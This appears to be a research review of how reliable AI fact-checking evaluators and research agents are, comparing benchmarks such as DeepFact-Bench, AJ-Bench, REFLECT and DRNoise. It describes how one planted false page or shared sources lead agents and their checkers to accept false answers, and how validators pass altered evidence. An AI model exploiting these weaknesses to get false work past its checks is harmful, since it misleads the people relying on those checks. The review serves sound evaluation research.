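The audited benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, has a test set of 621 claims. The researchers ran several evaluators on it, counting a claim as unsupported if the evidence contradicted it or was inconclusive. With GPT-4.1 as the underlying model, SAFE, which judges small facts from search snippets, got 55.9 percent right. GPT-Researcher, an open-source research agent reused as an evaluator, got 69.1 percent. DeepFact-Eval got 83.4 percent with GPT-4.1 and 87.2 percent with GPT-5.

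About 61 percent of the claims are supported, so an evaluator that accepted every claim would be more accurate than SAFE. Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistakes with very different consequences. A false acceptance leaves an error in the report, while a false rejection makes somebody spend time rechecking a correct claim.

*DeepFact* gives two further figures that make it possible to separate these mistakes. Precision (P) is the share of accepted claims that are in fact supported, and recall (R) is the share of supported claims that the evaluator accepts. Take 1,000 claims, of which 612 are supported. GPT-Researcher has a recall of 98.9 percent, so it accepts 605 of them. Its precision is 66.7 percent, so those 605 are two thirds of everything it accepts, and it must also accept about 302 unsupported claims. There are only 388 unsupported claims in total, so it accepts about 78 percent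 of them. As a formula, with s for the share of claims that are supported:

false acceptance rate = [s / (1 − s)] × R × (1 − P) / P

The supported share itself follows from the published accuracy, A:

s = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P) / P]

Most of the evaluators' figures give an s of 61 or 62 percent. The table uses 61.2 percent throughout, and its false acceptance rates are approximate.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
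|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 61% | 100% | 0% |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 20% | 59% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 78% | 1% |
| GPT-Researcher, larger search budget | 68.3% | 80% | 1% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 43% | 11% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepFact-Eval, GPT-5 | 87.2% | 20% | 8% |

SAFE tends to reject a claim when its search finds nothing, so it rejects most unsupported claims but also more than half of the supported ones. GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepts almost any claim if it can find pages on the same topic. It is only slightly better than accepting every claim, and a larger search budget raised its cost per claim from 18 to 28 cents without improving its accuracy.

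A research agent that writes good reports may still be unreliable at fact-checking them. To write a report, the agent has to find and combine relevant material, so a page on the right topic counts as a success. An evaluator also has to notice when that page covers a different group of patients or gives a weaker result than the report claims.

The table also shows that checking claims in groups of ten lowers accuracy by seven points, almost entirely because false acceptances nearly double, from 23 to 43 percent. This may not matter to someone who only wants a rough score for a report, but someone who wants to catch its errors should have each claim checked separately.

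Suppose a 300-claim report contains 15 errors, as in the example at the start. At these rates, DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 would catch about 12 of the errors and flag about 34 correct claims, so only one flag in four would be right. GPT-Researcher would catch three errors and flag three correct claims. SAFE would catch 12 errors, but a person would have to find them among about 180 flagged claims. Results on an actual report would probably be better, because DeepFact-Bench deliberately includes a larger share of important and doubtful claims than an average report.

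The ranking looks fairly secure. Claims from the same report tend to be right or wrong together, so the researchers tested the differences between evaluators by resampling whole reports. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 7.4 to 23.3. DeepFact-Eval's exact accuracy is less certain because of where the labels came from.

### An answer key that the evaluator helped to write

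Two of the three challengers used to revise DeepFact-Bench were versions of DeepFact-Eval. Whenever a student accepted one of their challenges, DeepFact-Eval's verdict became the correct answer. The researchers did not use SAFE or GPT-Researcher to challenge labels, explaining that no rival, including these two, did better than DeepFact-Eval on the planted-error claims. They scored both systems on the benchmark as it stood.

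A good evaluator will improve the labels and then match them because both are right. But it will also match them where it led the expert to accept something false, or where it and the expert made the same mistake from the start. The final labels were still wrong on 9 percent of the planted-error claims. At that rate, about 43 of the other 478 claims would have wrong labels, though the true number may be lower because the researchers designed the planted errors to be hard to spot. A perfect evaluator would lose points on all of these claims, while DeepFact-Eval would gain points wherever it shared the error. The GPT-5 version disagreed with the labels on only about 80 claims in total, so 43 wrong labels would affect its score a great deal.

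The planted-error claims are the best safeguard because the researchers fixed the answers to these claims before any evaluator saw them, and no audit can change the answers. DeepFact-Eval also leads on these claims, so the circularity doesn't explain its first place. A month after the audits, the students reviewed how the researchers had made the claims and agreed with 99.3 percent of the answers.

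*DeepFact* sets out further safeguards for future versions. AI auditors will make most of the updates, and the maintainers will call the experts back once those updates have changed more than 5 percent of the verdicts. The maintainers will also publish a log of changes, and anyone who reports a score must name the benchmark version. The researchers acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the labels to the challengers' reasoning style or search habits.

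One of the planned rules could make this risk worse. To save money, it lets a new evaluator dispute labels only if that evaluator beats the current benchmark on the planted-error claims. This would exclude an evaluator that is weaker overall but finds different sources, even though it might be the most likely to catch what DeepFact-Eval and the experts both missed. SmolAgents was far from perfect, but its challenges produced the largest improvement of the three rounds.

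Another way to avoid the circularity is to use labels that somebody else wrote. DeepFact-Eval matched 84.6 percent of the labels in SciFact, a set of scientific claims, and 82 percent in Factcheck-Bench, which contains claims from chatbot answers. In ExpertQA, where specialists labelled sentences from answers to their own questions, it matched the labels for only 55 percent of 200 sampled sentences.

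Many of these disagreements came from errors in the datasets. For example, SciFact labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The study behind the label found no convincing link for the gene's common variants, but its data suggested a higher risk for carriers of a rare one. After reviewing such cases, the researchers raised their accuracy estimates to 94.7 percent for SciFact and 93 percent for Factcheck-Bench.

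Those higher figures need some caution because, as in the earlier validation studies, the researchers reviewed only the disagreements and so didn't count errors that the evaluator shared with the original labels. The SciFact estimate also depends on ten cases that experts could settle, and they decided four in the evaluator's favour. For Factcheck-Bench, the researchers judged the disputes themselves. The ExpertQA review is more persuasive, because the experts saw neither the original label nor the evaluator's verdict, and they agreed with DeepFact-Eval in 28 of 30 cases.

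### The same judge with and without the web

DeepFact-Bench compares evaluators that differ in many ways at once, so it can't isolate what web access contributes. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had the same models judge the same answers, once with tools and once without. The benchmark also covers office software and databases, but 61 of its 155 tasks involve web search. For these, it collected 183 answers from the research products of Google, xAI and Perplexity and split them into single items. One task asks for three films that opened on the same day in China and the United States, and each film is an item.

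Most of the search tasks are "deep", meaning they take several steps of searching, and human annotators labelled their answers. The "wide" tasks ask for large tables of facts, and their answers were labelled by majority vote of six language models.

| Judge and task type | Wrong items accepted, without tools | With tools | Correct items rejected, without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
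| DeepSeek-V3.2, deep | 20.6% | 36.1% | 49.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, deep | 39.3% | 37.0% | 37.5% | 27.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, wide | 44.3% | 40.6% | 30.2% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, wide | 39.8% | 17.7% | 36.8% | 41.1% |

On deep tasks, the tools mostly helped the judges recognise correct items. Without tools, DeepSeek rejected about half of the correct items, presumably because it had no way to confirm them. With tools, it accepted more of the correct items, but also more of the wrong ones. Tools hardly helped GPT-5-mini catch wrong items on deep tasks but helped it a lot on wide tasks, where it also rejected slightly more correct items.

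Shi and colleagues summarise performance with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number. On deep tasks, tools raised DeepSeek's F1 from 62.9 to 82.1 and GPT-5-mini's from 68.4 to 75.7. But a judge that accepted every deep item would have an F1 of about 80, because the published error rates imply that about two thirds of those items are correct. Several models without tools scored around 81, which could mean that they judged well or that they accepted nearly everything. Accuracy, which the same error rates imply, is easier to interpret. With tools, it rose from about 60 to 76 percent for DeepSeek and from about 62 to 69 percent for GPT-5-mini.

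The researchers also examined why the judges with tools went wrong. For DeepSeek on deep tasks, only about 6 percent of the failures came from not using a tool or using the wrong one. In about 40 percent, the judge misinterpreted what the tool returned, and in about 54 percent it had accurate evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. This fits the results for GPT-Researcher, where a larger search budget didn't help. Some of the misinterpretations may have started when the same model summarised each long page, though, because it then judged from the summary.

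AJ-Bench probably understates the value of searching. Shi and colleagues left out tasks whose answers change quickly, such as those about prices or travel, because nobody could repeat the test later. A judge without web access should do worst on those tasks. The judges could also use the answers' own citations. In the one search example the paper prints in full, the judge checked a film's release dates by opening three pages, all cited in the answer.

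### Why published scores range from 48 to 95 percent

Other meta-evaluations tested judges on tasks that had little in common, and their results seem impossible to reconcile with these. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current judges are unreliable, with the best scoring below 55 percent. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of up to 94.7 percent on research reports. Both papers studied LLM judges that don't browse, and some of the models were the same.

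REFLECT, the benchmark in the first paper, pairs a research agent's original work with a version in which a language model has introduced a single flaw, such as a citation that doesn't support its claim. The flaw is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its tool use in 132 and its final report in 200. Two annotators checked that each flaw was present. The judge scores the two versions separately and succeeds only if it gives the original a strictly higher score. The highest success rates were 45.7 percent for reasoning, 54.5 percent for tool use and 47.5 percent for reports.

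A score below 50 percent can reflect ties rather than a preference for the flawed versions, because a tie counts as a failure. Ties are likely when a judge marks a long report on a coarse scale and the two versions differ in only one passage. When the judges looked at one passage at a time, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on reports rose from 32.5 to 56.9 percent, and GPT-5.4's rose from 38 to 55.3 percent. So part of the problem is that a single overall score is too coarse to reflect one error, which supports splitting a report into claims before checking it.

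Even so, the judges had particular trouble with evidence. In the tool-use pairs, GPT-5.4 noticed 90.9 percent of the cases in which the agent had picked the wrong tool, although there were only 11. No judge noticed more than 51.9 percent of the cases in which the agent made a claim that the retrieved sources didn't support. The judges could have compared the claim with the source, because the record of the agent's work includes what its tools returned. In the final reports, however, the best result for missing or off-topic content (43.1 percent) was lower than the best for unsupported or invented claims (51.8 percent).

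RuVerBench, the benchmark in the second paper, tests a much narrower task. The judge receives the research question, the report and one requirement from a rubric, and labels the requirement as met or unmet. The 94.7 percent is Gemini 3.1 Pro's score, which averages its accuracy on met and unmet requirements so that a judge can't do well by always giving the same answer. Human annotators scored 94.5 percent on the same measure. Their agreement with one another was 90.4 percent across the whole benchmark, which also includes coding tasks.

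That is excellent performance, but only at reading, because the evidence is always somewhere in the report. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that depended on missing outside information. Their example is a rubric that requires "the most up-to-date information" without fixing a source or a date. Nobody can check that from the report alone, so RuVerBench leaves out the kind of question for which an evaluator most needs the web.

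The remaining errors were familiar. Judges accepted requirements that the report only partly met, or they added conditions that weren't in the rubric. The best models had similar scores but mostly made these mistakes on different items.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful comparison because its evaluators must look for evidence, but only in a known place. Its benchmark contains 2,464 rubric requirements for 24 investment-banking tasks, and the evaluator can open the spreadsheets and slides that an agent produced. The best version of the paper's own evaluator, Gandalf, reached an F1 of 0.895 at identifying unmet requirements. Marking every requirement as unmet would have scored 0.504.

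Access to outside financial data made no measurable difference to Gandalf. Dücker and colleagues suggest this is probably because the agent had often already saved the relevant data in its files, and because many requirements include the expected value, such as a figure within 5 percent of $102.1 billion. Two bankers, judging independently, agreed on 92.1 percent of the requirements, so the researchers could use human labels without the repeated audits that DeepFact-Bench needed.

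| Benchmark | What the evaluator decides | Where the evidence is | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RuVerBench, research reports | Does the report meet this requirement? | In the report | 94.7% balanced accuracy |
| Dücker and colleagues' banking tasks | Do the files meet this requirement? | In the agent's files | F1 of 0.895 on unmet requirements |
| DeepFact-Bench | Is this claim supported? | On the open web | 87.2% accuracy |
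| AJ-Bench, deep search | Is this item correct? | On the web, often on cited pages | F1 of 82.1 with tools |
| REFLECT, research reports | Does the original score higher than the flawed copy? | Partly in the text | 47.5% accuracy, or 56.9% passage by passage |

The best results come from different tasks and use different units, so the table isn't a ranking. But much of the variation comes from whether the evaluator is given the evidence or has to find it. Models and people both do well when they are given the evidence and written criteria, and people can then supply a dependable answer key. An evaluator that has to find the evidence makes more mistakes, and so do the experts who check it.

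The size of the error matters too. RuVerBench and the banking tasks direct the evaluator to one requirement, whereas in REFLECT the judge must notice an unannounced change somewhere in a long text. DeepFact-Eval is between these extremes, because it is given the sentence to check but not told which word might be wrong.

The DeepFact-Bench figures are the most relevant ones for choosing a browsing evaluator. They suggest that in 2025 a careful evaluator accepted about one in five unsupported claims, while a carelessly adapted research agent accepted nearly four in five. Newer models may well do better, since switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 reduced both kinds of error. A high score on a rubric benchmark isn't good evidence of such an improvement, because a model can get better at reading reports without getting better at checking whether they are true.

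## Do evaluators trust the same sources, and the same wrong pages, as the agents they grade?

If a research agent copies a wrong figure from a web page, the evaluator needs a more accurate source to catch the mistake. It may miss the mistake for any of three reasons. Its search engine may return the same page. Its model may favour the same websites as the agent when the results disagree. And some pages state a false answer so directly that almost any model that finds them accepts it.

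The evidence on all three is indirect. It comes mostly from tests of search engines, shopping agents and research agents. Those tests did not compare the pages an evaluator opened with the pages the graded agent had used for the same claims. The evidence on evaluators is limited to scattered cases, such as the AJ-Bench judge that opened only pages cited in the answer.

### The same search results

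An evaluator can weigh only the pages its search engine returns, and the search engines behind AI chatbots return short lists. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* analysed 171,264 conversations that 613 people donated from four chatbots, along with the searches behind the answers.

| Average | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Results per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.1 | 14.1 | 43.2 |
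| Grok | 4.6 | 9.0 | 40.7 |
| Claude | 1.8 | 9.2 | 16.6 |
| DeepSeek | 2.6 | 5.5 | 14.4 |

Nearly all the pages that the chatbots cited came from these lists. The chatbots supplied about 5 percent or less of the addresses from memory, so a page that the search engine leaves out is unlikely to appear in the answer.

The ten most frequent sites supplied 21 percent of ChatGPT's results and 32 percent of Grok's. The top sites differed by platform. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results on ChatGPT and Grok and ranked high on DeepSeek, but did not appear in Claude's. Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media and shopping platform, was prominent on DeepSeek and absent from the other three.

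People ask different things on different platforms, which could explain some of these differences. The researchers therefore also sent the same 1,000 prompts to a model from each company, and the favoured sites still differed. In that test, the top ten sites supplied 48 percent of the results for OpenAI's model, but it searched the web for only 140 of the prompts, so the figure reflects a narrow range of subjects.

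*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search engines with Google and Bing, using 55,936 queries. The AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while Google and Bing listed an average of 10.3 on their first page. Only 38 percent of the websites appeared in both kinds of engine, and 37 percent appeared only in the AI answers. The AI engines also spread their citations slightly more evenly across websites than Google and Bing. This is consistent with the chatbot study, because citations can be less concentrated than Google's results and still depend heavily on ten sites.

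These differences help an evaluator that uses a different search engine from the agent's. Evaluators that search through Google, such as those in *DeepFact* and *DeepResearchEval*, will often find different websites from an agent with its own index. Even among Google's own products, at least 30 percent of the websites differed between ordinary search, AI Mode and the Gemini chatbot.

However, the engines agree most at the top of the list. When an AI engine cited a website that Bing also returned for the same query, Bing ranked the site first 23 percent of the time. The figure for Google was 15 percent, and an even spread over ten places would give 10 percent. An evaluator that reads only the first few results will therefore find the agent's sources more often than the overall overlap suggests.

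The engines may also share bad pages more than good ones. Security companies had flagged 439 of the roughly 125,000 websites in the study as malicious. For queries where two engines both returned malicious sites, Zhang and colleagues divided the number of malicious sites they shared by the number of different malicious sites across the two lists. This overlap averaged more than 50 percent for 85 percent of the engine pairs. For websites in general, the average overlap between an AI engine and a traditional one was below 40 percent. However, a site that spreads malware is not the same as a page with a false claim, and most of these answers contained only one flagged site, so the overlap was usually either 0 or 100 percent.

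How many sources an evaluator shares with an agent on the same platform may depend on the platform. Sharma and Suchdev (2026), in *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, had two agents compare Microsoft and Alphabet as businesses, 18 times each. Some prompts asked for special attention to growth or resilience, but this had no detectable effect on which sources the reports cited. Any two reports by the agent built on an OpenAI model shared 44 percent of their sources on average, compared with 5 percent for the agent built on an Anthropic model.

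The OpenAI agent cited about seven sources per report, and 94 percent of its citations went to the same nine documents, mostly the companies' own filings. The Anthropic agent cited about 35 sources per report and 391 different ones over its 18 runs. The test covered one task on one day, and the agents differed in their tools and settings as well as their models. Still, the results give a rough idea of how much an evaluator's sources would overlap with the agent's if both used the same model and search tool. An evaluator like the OpenAI agent would often read the agent's own sources, which is fine when they are official filings, while one like the Anthropic agent would mostly read other pages.

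Different pages don't always provide independent evidence. In the Danish insulation example, two reports could cite different copies of the news agency's mistake and have zero overlap by this measure.

Switching the evaluator to a different search index can reduce false acceptances from pages it shares with the agent, but it can also increase false rejections. If the evaluator's search engine returns nothing from Reddit, for example, the evaluator may be unable to confirm a correct claim about what users complain about in a product. It would then mark the claim as unknown or unsupported.

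### The same taste in websites

After a search, the model has to choose which results to rely on. Source bias is a systematic preference for some sites or kinds of text that is unrelated to their reliability. If the evaluator and the agent have the same bias, they may rely on the same page even when their search engines return different lists.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, tested 12 models as agents that search the web for products, hotels or scholarly papers and choose among up to ten results. To separate the website's effect from the item's quality, they compared items that met the same requirements but came from different sites. They also rotated each list until every item had appeared once in every position. From these comparisons they gave each site a score for each model. A score of 10 means the model is expected to pick the site's items 10 percentage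 points more often than an average site's.

Every model preferred some sites and avoided others across products, hotels and papers. For the 12 most common sites, 110 of the 144 model-site pairs showed a statistically significant preference for or against the site. The median score was +15 for preferred sites and −18 for avoided ones.

The models also largely agreed with each other. For 10 of the 12 sites, no model favoured the site while another avoided it. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia. The models came from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, so an evaluator from a different company than the agent would not necessarily favour different sites.

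These preferences could outweigh an item's quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other and the model chose only one of them. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the typical model chose the worse item 68 percent of the time. That figure was 2 percent in the reverse case and 19 percent when both sites were neutral.

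Items from preferred sites might be better in ways the requirements missed, so Song and colleagues swapped the source names and left the titles and content unchanged. All 12 models chose the same item more often when it carried the name of a preferred site, by 19 to 65 percentage points for products and 9 to 21 points for papers. The difference was smaller for hotels, and for three models the hotel result could have been due to chance. In another test, they hid all signs of the source and then restored them step by step. Restoring the web address alone accounted for most of the effect.

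Models seem to use the source to fill gaps in the content. When a product page left out the price, some models justified choosing a preferred shop by saying it was usually cheap. Adding the same price to both products reduced the preferred shop's share of choices in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 percentage points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference.

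An evaluator that reads only snippets also has to fill in missing details, such as the year. If it assumes the year is right because the site is well known, it is probably making the same assumption as the agent.

In the same study, the researchers invented shops and trained three models to pick the better of two products. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80 percent of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70 to 75 percent of the time, even when the products were equally good. Models from different companies may therefore acquire similar preferences if they learn from similar examples.

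In the shopping tests, the items met the requirements equally well, so there was little reason to prefer one site. For factual claims, a site's reputation is some evidence of whether the claim is true, so an evaluator should normally believe a regulator's register over an anonymous post. But a shared preference does damage when the trusted site is wrong, because neither the agent nor the evaluator then has a reason to look at the less prestigious page that is right.

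### Early and repeated evidence

The order of the results may matter too. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), Zhan, Fan and colleagues reconstructed the searches and intermediate notes of six research agents, including those of Google, OpenAI and Perplexity. The agents answered DeepHalluBench, 100 questions that the researchers had chosen or altered to be hard. The researchers grouped the retrieved passages by content, ranked the groups by relevance, and recorded which groups the agent had used to support a claim.

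The agents drew mostly on evidence from early in their search, even when later results were more relevant. Zhan and colleagues call this the "Anchor Effect". They also describe a "Homogeneity Bias", a preference for evidence that many passages repeat. Among the most relevant quarter of the groups of passages, the agents ignored 83.6 percent of the small groups and 74.4 percent of the large ones. All six agents ignored a larger share of the small groups.

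The second finding is weaker than it looks because a group counted as used if the agent used any one of its passages, which gave larger groups more chances to count. If a small group goes unused 83.6 percent of the time and the agent picks passages at random, a group twice that size would go unused only about 70 percent of the time (0.836²). Group size alone could therefore explain the observed difference, even if the agent had no preference for repetition. The anchor effect also has other possible explanations. For example, an agent that has already answered most of the question needs less from its later searches.

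*DeepRewind* (2026) gives better evidence that early material affects the outcome, because its researchers controlled what the agent saw first. An open research agent running on GPT-4o started with evidence that was neutral, supportive, contradictory or distracting. Its reports were best after neutral evidence and worst after contradictory evidence. Its resistance to misleading early evidence was 61 percent for distracting material, 44 percent for supportive material and 38 percent for contradictory material. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

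*Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026), as Sharma and Suchdev describe it, examines whether the documents an agent reads reflect the evidence in a fixed pool of candidates. To isolate the effect of a change, it saves the agent's state beforehand and reuses the same random numbers afterwards. The same design would suit evaluators, because an evaluator that happens to read only one side of evenly divided evidence will reach a wrong or overconfident verdict, however carefully it reads.

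Unlike an agent, an evaluator starts by reading the claim, often with the rest of the report around it. If early material influences evaluators as much as it influences agents, the report may anchor the evaluator's judgment.

### When one false page is enough

*DRNoise* (2026) tested what happens when a research agent's search results include a single false page. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier had a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document states the answer, Brindle Components, so the agent has to combine a supplier directory with certificate dates and delivery records. A second set of records, from accounts and gate logs, leads to the same answer.

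Each task has two versions. In the clean version, the agent can search these records along with a large collection of unrelated documents. The noisy version keeps all the true records and adds one ordinary-looking document, such as a short review in a trade publication, that names another supplier, Orison Fabrication.

| Model | Correct, clean | Correct, noisy | Solved tasks that switched to the planted answer |
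|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only the tasks the model solved in the clean version, so it shows how often the model replaced a correct answer with the planted one. Qwen solved few tasks there, so its small drop in accuracy isn't evidence of resistance.

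The figures also put a lower limit on how often two models made the same mistake. Of the 100 tasks, DeepSeek switched to the planted answer on about 87 and MiMo on about 79, so they must have given the same false answer on at least 66. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, which were more resistant, the minimum is about 35. If either model in a pair had checked the other's work by researching the question again, it would have confirmed the false answer on all of those tasks.

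With the false page present, GPT-5.4's average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5, and the number of tasks on which it retrieved a complete set of records fell from 45 to 16. It still found at least one true record every time. On the 68 tasks where it switched to the planted answer, it had retrieved both true and false evidence, but it had retrieved a complete set of records on only 10 of them.

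In the clean version, GPT-5.4 could often work out the answer from an incomplete set of evidence. It solved 81 tasks in this run but had a complete set for only 45. The drop in searching is consistent with the agent stopping once it had a ready-made answer, but it doesn't explain every error.

*DRNoise* separates two ways to fail with a simple formula:

d = (1 − r) δ₀ + r δ₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the planted answer, and r is the probability that it finds evidence against that answer before it stops. The agent gives the planted answer with probability δ₀ if it doesn't find such evidence, and with probability δ₁ if it does. More searching can raise r, but lowering δ₁ requires better use of the evidence. The researchers read three of the failed runs closely. In one, the agent stopped before it had enough evidence. In the other two, it had retrieved records that refuted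 the planted answer but gave that answer anyway.

They then varied the false page, the instructions and the evidence, again with GPT-5.4:

| Noisy version, GPT-5.4 | Correct out of 100 | Switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|
| False page is a trade review (baseline) | 12 | 84.0% |
| False page is an anonymous forum post | 35 | 54.3% |
| False page is an official audit report | 12 | 82.7% |
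| General instruction to verify | 28 | 69.1% |
| Warning not to rely on summaries | 67 | 19.8% |
| Requirement to cite two underlying records | 64 | 21.0% |
| One page states the true answer | 63 | 35.8% |
| All records supplied, no searching needed | 91 | 8.0% |

The apparent source made some difference. GPT-5.4 was less likely to believe an anonymous forum post than a trade review, although the post was also more tentative, which may have contributed. Making the false page look official had no further effect, since a trade review was already credible enough.

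The general instruction told the agent to make sure that the retrieved documents supported its answer, and to keep searching rather than stop at the first plausible answer. A typical evaluator's instructions are similar, and this one left most of the errors in place. The two stronger instructions worked much better, but they warned the agent that a summary stating the answer might conflict with the underlying records, and told it to follow the records in that case. Someone setting up an evaluator seldom knows in advance what the false page will look like.

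When GPT-5.4 was given all the records, it solved every task without the false page and 91 with it. Evidently it can reconcile the evidence in most cases when it doesn't have to find it first. But when it had to search, a page with the true answer did not fully fix the problem, and it still gave the planted answer on over a third of the tasks it had originally solved.

The problem also appeared with another agent and with another search method. With the research agent MiroFlow, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70 to 22 percent. With a search engine that matches keywords instead of meaning, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 clean tasks and switched to the planted answer on all 23.

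It is unclear how much of this would apply to a browsing evaluator. The tasks favoured the false page, because it gave the answer in one sentence while the truth was spread over many records. On most real topics, at least one page states the correct answer. An evaluator's job is also easier in one respect, because it can reject the claim that Orison Fabrication met both conditions by finding one late delivery or an expired certificate. The research agent also had to rule out every other supplier.

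However, the evaluator already has the false answer when it starts searching. If it searches for "Orison Fabrication certified on-time deliveries", the planted review is likely to be the best match. DREAM leaves the claimed value out of its queries, which should help, but a neutral query can also find the review. GPT-5.4 retrieved the false page in all 100 noisy runs, even though the question didn't mention the false answer.

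### Checking the copy or the original

Sometimes the evaluator gets false evidence directly from the agent rather than from its own search. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built a financial assistant with an automatic validator, which checks that every number in an answer matches the notes the assistant worked from. When they asked how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter, the assistant presented sample data about AMD as NVIDIA's. The validator passed the answer because the numbers matched the notes.

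The researchers then measured this weakness in a controlled experiment. They took 60 questions about company filings, each with a passage containing the right figure, and changed only that figure, by 18 to 27 percent. A small language model, Mistral-7B, answered from the altered passages, and two checks judged its answers. The shared-evidence check passed an answer if its figure appeared in the altered passage. The independent check passed it only if the figure appeared in the original. The researchers repeated the test on 40 questions with DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model that reasons step by step before it answers.

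| | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-R1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, original passage | 50% | 35% |
| Correct answers, altered passage | 0% | 3% |
| Altered-passage answers flagged by the shared-evidence check | 35% | 68% |
| Altered-passage answers flagged by the independent check | 77% | 90% |

The shared-evidence check can flag only figures that are missing from the altered passage, such as those the model copied badly, so it cannot detect the planted error. The reasoning model's result was 68 percent because its answers more often contained figures that were in neither version of the passage, not because the check was different. The independent check missed 23 percent of Mistral's answers, presumably because the wrong figure also appeared in the original passage.

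Asking the model again didn't help. Rajpurohit and colleagues had it answer each question five times. With the original passage, the answers agreed 55 percent of the time, and the most common one was right half the time. With the altered passage, which gave a wrong number, they agreed 59 percent of the time, so they seemed certain even though the most common answer was never right.

Mistral still got half the questions wrong when the passage was unaltered, and neither the independent check nor the other one caught any of those mistakes. The model had apparently picked a real number from the passage that answered a different question. An independent source protects against bad evidence, but the evaluator must still understand which number the claim is about.

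The 77 and 90 percent are upper limits for this kind of check, because the researchers supplied the correct passage, whereas a browsing evaluator would have to find it. Both models were small by current standards, each test ran only once, and simple code compared the numbers. Neither of these checks could notice that an altered figure doesn't fit the rest of the passage, but a stronger evaluator might.

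A citation check resembles the experiment's shared-evidence check because it reads the page that the agent cited. A browsing evaluator resembles the independent check only if its search reaches the company's filing. If it finds another news story that copied the same wrong figure, it has in effect repeated the shared-evidence check on a different website. At Mistral's rates, an evaluator that reached the original source for half of the claims would flag about 56 percent of the errors, midway between 35 and 77 percent.

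## Do evaluators stop searching too early, and would more searching help?

After each search, an evaluator has to decide whether to give a verdict or search again. If it stops too soon, it may miss the decisive page. If it carries on, it uses up a limited budget on searches that may add nothing. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, a method for teaching models when to stop, express this trade-off by valuing an answer at step t as

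γ^t × r_t

Here r_t is the quality of the answer, and γ, which is at most 1, discounts later answers. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an evaluator that stopped now would be right 70 percent of the time. If one more search would raise that to 80 percent, the evaluator should search, because 0.95 × 80 is 76. If the search would raise accuracy only to 73 percent, it should stop, because 0.95 × 73 is about 69. In practice the evaluator has to guess what the next search will find.

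That guess matters more for an evaluator than for a research agent, because the agent can leave out a point it can't document, while the evaluator has to judge whatever the report claims. One good page may be enough to confirm a claim. One page can also refute it, for example if a company's records show it was founded in 1920 and the report says 1850. But a search that finds nothing is very weak evidence about whether the claim is true.

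In the earlier example of a 300-claim report with 15 errors, one true claim in ten might depend on something the evaluator can't reach, such as a printed book. In that case, the evaluator will find no support for about 29 true claims, however long it searches. Even if it also finds no support for any of the 15 false claims, about two thirds of the unsupported claims will be true.

An evaluator that stops early can therefore accept a false claim because the first page it finds supports it, as in the Danish insulation example, or reject a true one because it treats an empty search as disproof.

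Some evaluators have instructions not to treat missing evidence as refutation. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that writes out a language model's knowledge as an encyclopedia, lets its fact-checker mark a claim "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts it. If the evidence neither supports nor contradicts the claim, the verdict must be "insufficient". Without this rule, according to the project, a naive judge confuses the two verdicts and labels too many claims false. The rule gives an empty search the right label, but it doesn't help the evaluator decide when to stop searching. *FineVerify* (2026), in which a search agent checks candidate answers, leaves that decision to the model, which may search several times "if needed".

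### How research agents decide to stop

Most of the direct evidence is about agents that answer questions. In *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench, which examines each step of an agent's search. They rated whether the evidence at each step was clear and whether it was sufficient, then counted how often an agent answered without ever having evidence that was both. A language model labelled the 28,493 runs in the main test, after the researchers had compared its labels with those of human experts.

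| Agents based on Qwen2.5-7B | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Original model with worked examples | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained to search by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Training helped a great deal, but the trained agents still answered without good evidence in over a third of runs. Those answers were seldom right. Accuracy was 8.4 percent with no supporting evidence, compared with 31.6 percent with good evidence.

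These figures also include runs in which the agent searched for a long time and found nothing good, so they don't measure premature stopping alone. More searching would have helped only if the agent had also changed its queries. Shao and colleagues found that agents recovered fastest from poor results when they refined a query or followed up on something they had found. Repeating a query made little difference.

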